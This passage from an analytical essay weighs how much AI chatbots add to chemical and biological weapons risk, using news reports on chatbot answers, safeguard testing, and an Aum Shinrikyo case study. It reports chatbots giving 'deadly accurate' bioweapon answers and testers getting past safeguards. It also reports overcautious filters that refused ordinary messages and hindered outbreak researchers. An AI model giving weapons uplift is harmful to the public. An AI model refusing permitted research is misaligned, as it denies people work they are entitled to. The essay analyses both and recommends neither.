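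The Journal's sources, who included current and former employees of AI companies, said that experts in biology and terrorism had reviewed the exchanges and found some of the answers "deadly accurate." According to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, some were also simple enough for a person with high-school biology to follow. This is stronger evidence than a count of refusals, because specialists judged the content. But these accounts don't include the number of users, out of hundreds, who got such an answer. Experts can also confirm that instructions are correct without knowing whether the person who asked could carry them out. Most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could not finish the work, even with eight weeks to practise.

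OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers users to law enforcement when it considers a threat credible, so it presumably did not consider these users credible threats. Herald Business notes that no US law requires AI companies to report such questions. The decision is hard to assess without the conversations. Somebody who asks about poison may be a novelist, a worried parent or someone planning a murder, and reporting everyone who asks would refer many innocent people to the police. But if OpenAI misjudged one of the suspended users, that person could still ask another chatbot.

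In its reply, OpenAI said that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. It also said that its safeguards had become significantly stronger. That may well be true, since the earliest of these exchanges date from around the time it introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5. The Decoder reported, however, that OpenAI had classed GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, that employees continued to find problematic answers after the release, and that the company lowered the model's risk rating that autumn.

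"Hundreds" counts only the users who were detected. A hypothetical company that found 300 people asking such questions would have about 333 in total if its monitoring caught 90 percent of them, but 3,000 if it caught 10 percent. Monitoring is also more likely to catch blunt questions, such as an open request for a poison recipe, than careful ones, such as the covert producer's questions about staffing. The Journal's investigation also included Cisco's test, which at least shows that skilled testers could still get past the safeguards of several chatbots in 2026.

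Pearl doubts that chatbots add much for now, and suspects that reliable books are more dangerous. He cites a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and later used the motorcycles in an attack. A good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them too, and they needed a lot of practice either way. If the report is accurate, this is one of the few cases of people using a chatbot's technical advice in a completed attack. The question was about motorcycle mechanics, so it fell outside what a filter for weapons or biology is meant to block.

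### Researchers whom safeguards stopped

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. The concern is legitimate, though a company about to lose customers to a more permissive rival would also have a commercial reason to raise it. The Journal's investigation also reported that Claude's restrictions hindered US public-health researchers during the hantavirus outbreak.

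When a filter wrongly blocks researchers during an outbreak, they lose time they can't recover while people are still catching the disease. A report that Claude hindered their work shows that a filter can obstruct some of the people whose job is to limit the harm from dangerous pathogens. It is not evidence that more people fell ill, and the researchers may have other tools.

The early filter on Fable 5 blocked far more than dangerous questions. In Mint's *Anthropic's new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*, Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, says the model refused everything he typed, including "hello". He suspected that the biology in his chat history was the cause. If he was right, the filter had a weakness common to stateful safeguards. Checking earlier conversations can expose a dangerous task split across several chats, but it may also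 flag a cancer researcher whose chats are full of biology.

Anthropic replied that it had to be overly conservative at first to keep malicious users from doing highly risky research. Its August revision of the filter mainly helped with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. A scientist investigating a virus outbreak would therefore have gained less from the revision than a student would.

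Anthropic has set up a biology access programme for such scientists in partnership with the US government. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, told the New York Times that companies should restrict a broader range of biological information and give it only to approved users, according to Ynetnews. A federal health agency would be among the easiest institutions to approve, but someone would have to complete the paperwork before the next outbreak.

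Anthropic's figure of 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks counts a student's blocked question about mitochondria the same as a blocked question from an outbreak team, so it doesn't measure how much this harm has fallen.

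## What building a dangerous plant has required besides instructions

The virologists and weapons engineers in Anthropic's cases already had expertise, and several had institutions or hardware behind them. A private group has to assemble all of this itself. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, tried to do so in the early 1990s and built a nerve gas factory near Mount Fuji. On 20 March 1995, its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people, by the count at the time, and injuring thousands.

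The most detailed account of the factory is *Aum Shinrikyo*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. The first edition (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) drew on interviews and correspondence with the group's former leaders. The second edition (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) added evidence from key insiders and corrected the first on whether the factory had ever produced anything.

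### A billion dollars and no factory output

Aum could afford almost anything it wanted to build. Its assets grew from about $4.3 million in 1989 to about $1 billion in 1995, according to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff statement from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations written seven months after the attack. Members gave up their savings and homes, and the group also ran computer shops, noodle restaurants and a tea plantation. According to a Journeyman Pictures documentary, developing the nerve gas cost $50 million. That figure is hard to check, but the group could have paid several times as much.

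It also had trained people. Its "science ministry" reportedly had more than 300 members, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The minister was a physicist who had done research at a steel company. The chief scientist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the group had better research facilities than his university.

About 100 members built and ran the factory, where the group planned to make 70 tonnes of nerve gas. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the factory never reached production. The group made nerve gas only in its laboratories, but it made enough there to kill people in two attacks.

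The builders had rushed, and the factory leaked. A serious accident occurred on 9 July 1994. The group tried and failed to recruit an experienced Russian chemical engineer to fix the factory, and stopped operating it that December. One insider thought mass production was still a few years away. By his estimate, the group needed at least as much time again as it had spent since starting its chemical weapons work in 1993.

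### What the neighbours and the police noticed

Aum hid some of its activities behind companies and false descriptions. According to Journeyman Pictures, the factory's building permit described it as an office block. In May 1990 the group used a dummy company for another site, at Namino, and that October a Japanese court found members guilty of breaking a land-use law. The Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told* reports that in 1987 the group set up a New York office that tried to obtain advanced equipment and software.

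The group still attracted attention. In June 1993, about 100 people in Tokyo complained of fumes from a building linked to the group. In July 1994, a strong smell spread over the dairy farms around its compound near Mount Fuji. Police went to the compound but took the matter no further after the group refused to let them in, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

The law partly explains why. Tokyo had recognised Aum as a religious corporation in August 1989, which brought tax breaks and barred the authorities from investigating its "religious activities or doctrine". Officials took that phrase to cover almost everything a religious group did, including its businesses. Police could still investigate crimes, and relatives had been reporting kidnappings and assaults since 1989, but Japanese officials told the Senate staff that such investigations were difficult if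 not impossible in practice.

Even so, Danzig and colleagues found that police attention, though intermittent, greatly hindered the weapons work. For example, according to the Senate staff, the group apparently feared a search after the smell in July 1994 and destroyed equipment it had used in an earlier attack. It may have lacked that equipment when it attacked the subway the following March. Accidents, by contrast, did not deter the group.

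The police finally planned a large raid on Aum to look for a kidnapped man. Aum members in the armed forces warned the group's leaders, who ordered the subway attack to disrupt the search. Between late March and early September 1995, police carried out more than 500 raids and arrested 398 members.

### Obstacles that advice could have eased

Fault-finding is the clearest case where advice could help. Aum had chemists but could not get the experienced engineer it wanted, and its own people did not get the factory working. A good adviser might have warned the group earlier that it was building too fast, or helped it understand why things kept going wrong. Such advice saves time by reducing trial and error.

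Secrecy made the shortage of skills worse. Danzig and colleagues found that it limited the group's access to outside experts who could have helped, since any of them might talk. Consulting a chatbot instead removes some of that risk if the provider doesn't monitor the conversations or doesn't recognise the project.

It is less certain that a chatbot can help with coordination. Aum's leaders were badly placed to judge technical questions. A chatbot can help a hundred people keep to one plan, and it can tell a leader that his schedule is unrealistic, but a leader who overrules his own chemists can ignore a chatbot too. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial often ended up with worse answers than the model gave alone, even though they had no leader to please.

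Advice would have helped much less with the other obstacles. Somebody had to buy materials from suppliers who might ask questions, and build the factory. The workers had to be near dangerous chemicals day after day, whatever anyone had told them about the risks. The factory also stood among farms, with people downwind.

These obstacles overlap, however. Fewer leaks would have meant fewer injuries and fewer smells for the neighbours to report, so sound safety advice can also make a covert producer's site harder to notice.

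### Checks on a plant today

Some of the controls that now apply to such a site didn't exist when Aum built its factory, and others existed but failed to stop it. The Australia Group, an informal body of more than 40 governments, coordinates export licensing for chemicals and equipment that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. Companies that sell the most sensitive chemicals also have legal duties in many countries, such as checking buyers or reporting suspicious orders. These controls on purchases work best on goods with few ordinary uses and do little about the general supplies that any factory buys.

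Permits and inspections cover the site itself. The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 requires anyone who holds dangerous substances above set quantities to notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. Operators with larger quantities must also submit a safety report and prepare emergency plans. Inspectors normally visit these operators' sites every year and the others at least every three years. In the United States, workplace and environmental agencies run comparable safety programmes. A separate American programme to keep dangerous chemicals from terrorists lapsed in July 2023, when Congress did not renew it.

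The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons and requires each member to make the ban part of its criminal law. Governments must declare sites that make or use certain listed chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit some of them. In April 1995, a month after the Tokyo subway attack, Japan passed a law specifically against making or possessing sarin and similar gases. It ratified the treaty that September.

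All three kinds of check work much better for supervising people who come forward than for finding people who don't. A covert producer won't notify a safety inspector, and his government can't declare a plant it doesn't know about. The checks still make his work harder, because he must either lie to officials or explain to builders, suppliers and neighbours why his site has no permit.

Aum's history suggests that enforcement matters more than the number of rules. Japan already had building permits, land-use law and police in 1994, but the police stood outside the compound and then left. In December 1995, parliament amended the law on religious corporations to give the authorities more oversight, which addressed a weakness that a new chemical control would not have fixed.

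### How much the knowledge matters

People who study such weapons disagree about how much a chatbot's answers add, given the other obstacles to building one. Aum is the best evidence for those who think they add very little. It had money, laboratories and trained chemists, and its factory still failed. Its biological weapons programme did worse. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes that resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation were not enough to produce a weapon capable of mass casualties. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial also supports this view, since novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it.

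Chemistry may depend less on hands-on feel than biology does. At the launch of the first edition of CNAS's study, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes such a feel, whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he was right, written advice should help more in chemistry. But he said this before the second edition found that Aum's factory had never reached production. Aum's chemists could make the gas in a laboratory but failed to make it on an industrial scale.

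Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, argues for taking chatbots' answers more seriously. She accepts that generative AI doesn't remove the physical constraints, but she is concerned about the earlier stage, when a person is still learning and deciding whether a plan is feasible. A chatbot answers follow-up questions and keeps track of what the user has already asked, which can give someone with a relevant background more confidence to proceed. Using a chatbot can also make that person harder to notice, because intelligence services traditionally look for unusual purchases, movements of trained people and suspicious laboratory work, and a private conversation with a chatbot involves none of these.

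Alexe cites a plot that police in the Indian state of Gujarat disrupted in November 2025. A doctor had allegedly set up a laboratory in his apartment to make a toxin, and used search engines and at least one chatbot to research materials and suppliers. Investigators concluded that he had not yet succeeded. The chatbot evidently hadn't gotten him to a working product, but that may only be because the police arrived in time. Alexe's account relies on a private firm's assessment, which doesn't establish what the doctor would have managed with search engines alone.

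A small calculation shows why the two sides can look at the same obstacles and reach different conclusions. Suppose a project must get past five independent barriers, and has a 30 percent chance at each. Its chance of getting past all five is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0024

or about one in 400. If an adviser raises the chance to 50 percent at three of the barriers, the overall chance becomes

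0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.011

or about one in 90. The adviser has made success more than four times as likely, and failure is still almost certain. Someone who worries about a rare catastrophe will care about the fourfold increase, while someone asking whether a particular plotter will succeed will say that little has changed. The numbers are invented, and real barriers aren't independent. If one of them is close to impassable, such as getting a controlled material, improving the others barely changes the result in absolute terms.

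Advice is therefore probably most useful to a group that already has money, premises and people. Few groups do, which limits the danger. But Aum is a less reassuring example for the same reason, since it had a billion dollars and still couldn't get the one engineer it needed. A chatbot wouldn't fully replace someone who has run a chemical plant for twenty years, but it might have supplied some of the knowledge Aum lacked.

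### What one failure can settle

Aum's case shows that money, trained chemists and a method that works in the laboratory do not guarantee a working factory. A failed factory does not mean that the public is safe, however, because the group killed people with what its laboratories made. The case also shows that a plant can alarm its neighbours without anyone stopping it.

One case isn't enough to establish how often such projects fail. One failure in one attempt is consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from zero to 95 percent. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, published by NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the group a key data point because there are so few cases. Aum was also unusual. Its leader claimed to levitate, its managers rushed the work, and its legal status shielded it from the police. A more patient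 group might have got further with the same chemists, while one without that legal protection might have lost its factory after the first complaint.

Much of the evidence is testimony from former members, some of them on death row when they spoke. They may have forgotten things or wanted to play down their part, and new testimony even changed the CNAS team's conclusion about whether the factory had worked. Japan executed 13 members in 2018, including the chief scientist, so nobody can ask him what delayed the factory or whether better advice would have solved the problem. Danzig and colleagues still read the history as a warning, because the group kept going after every accident.
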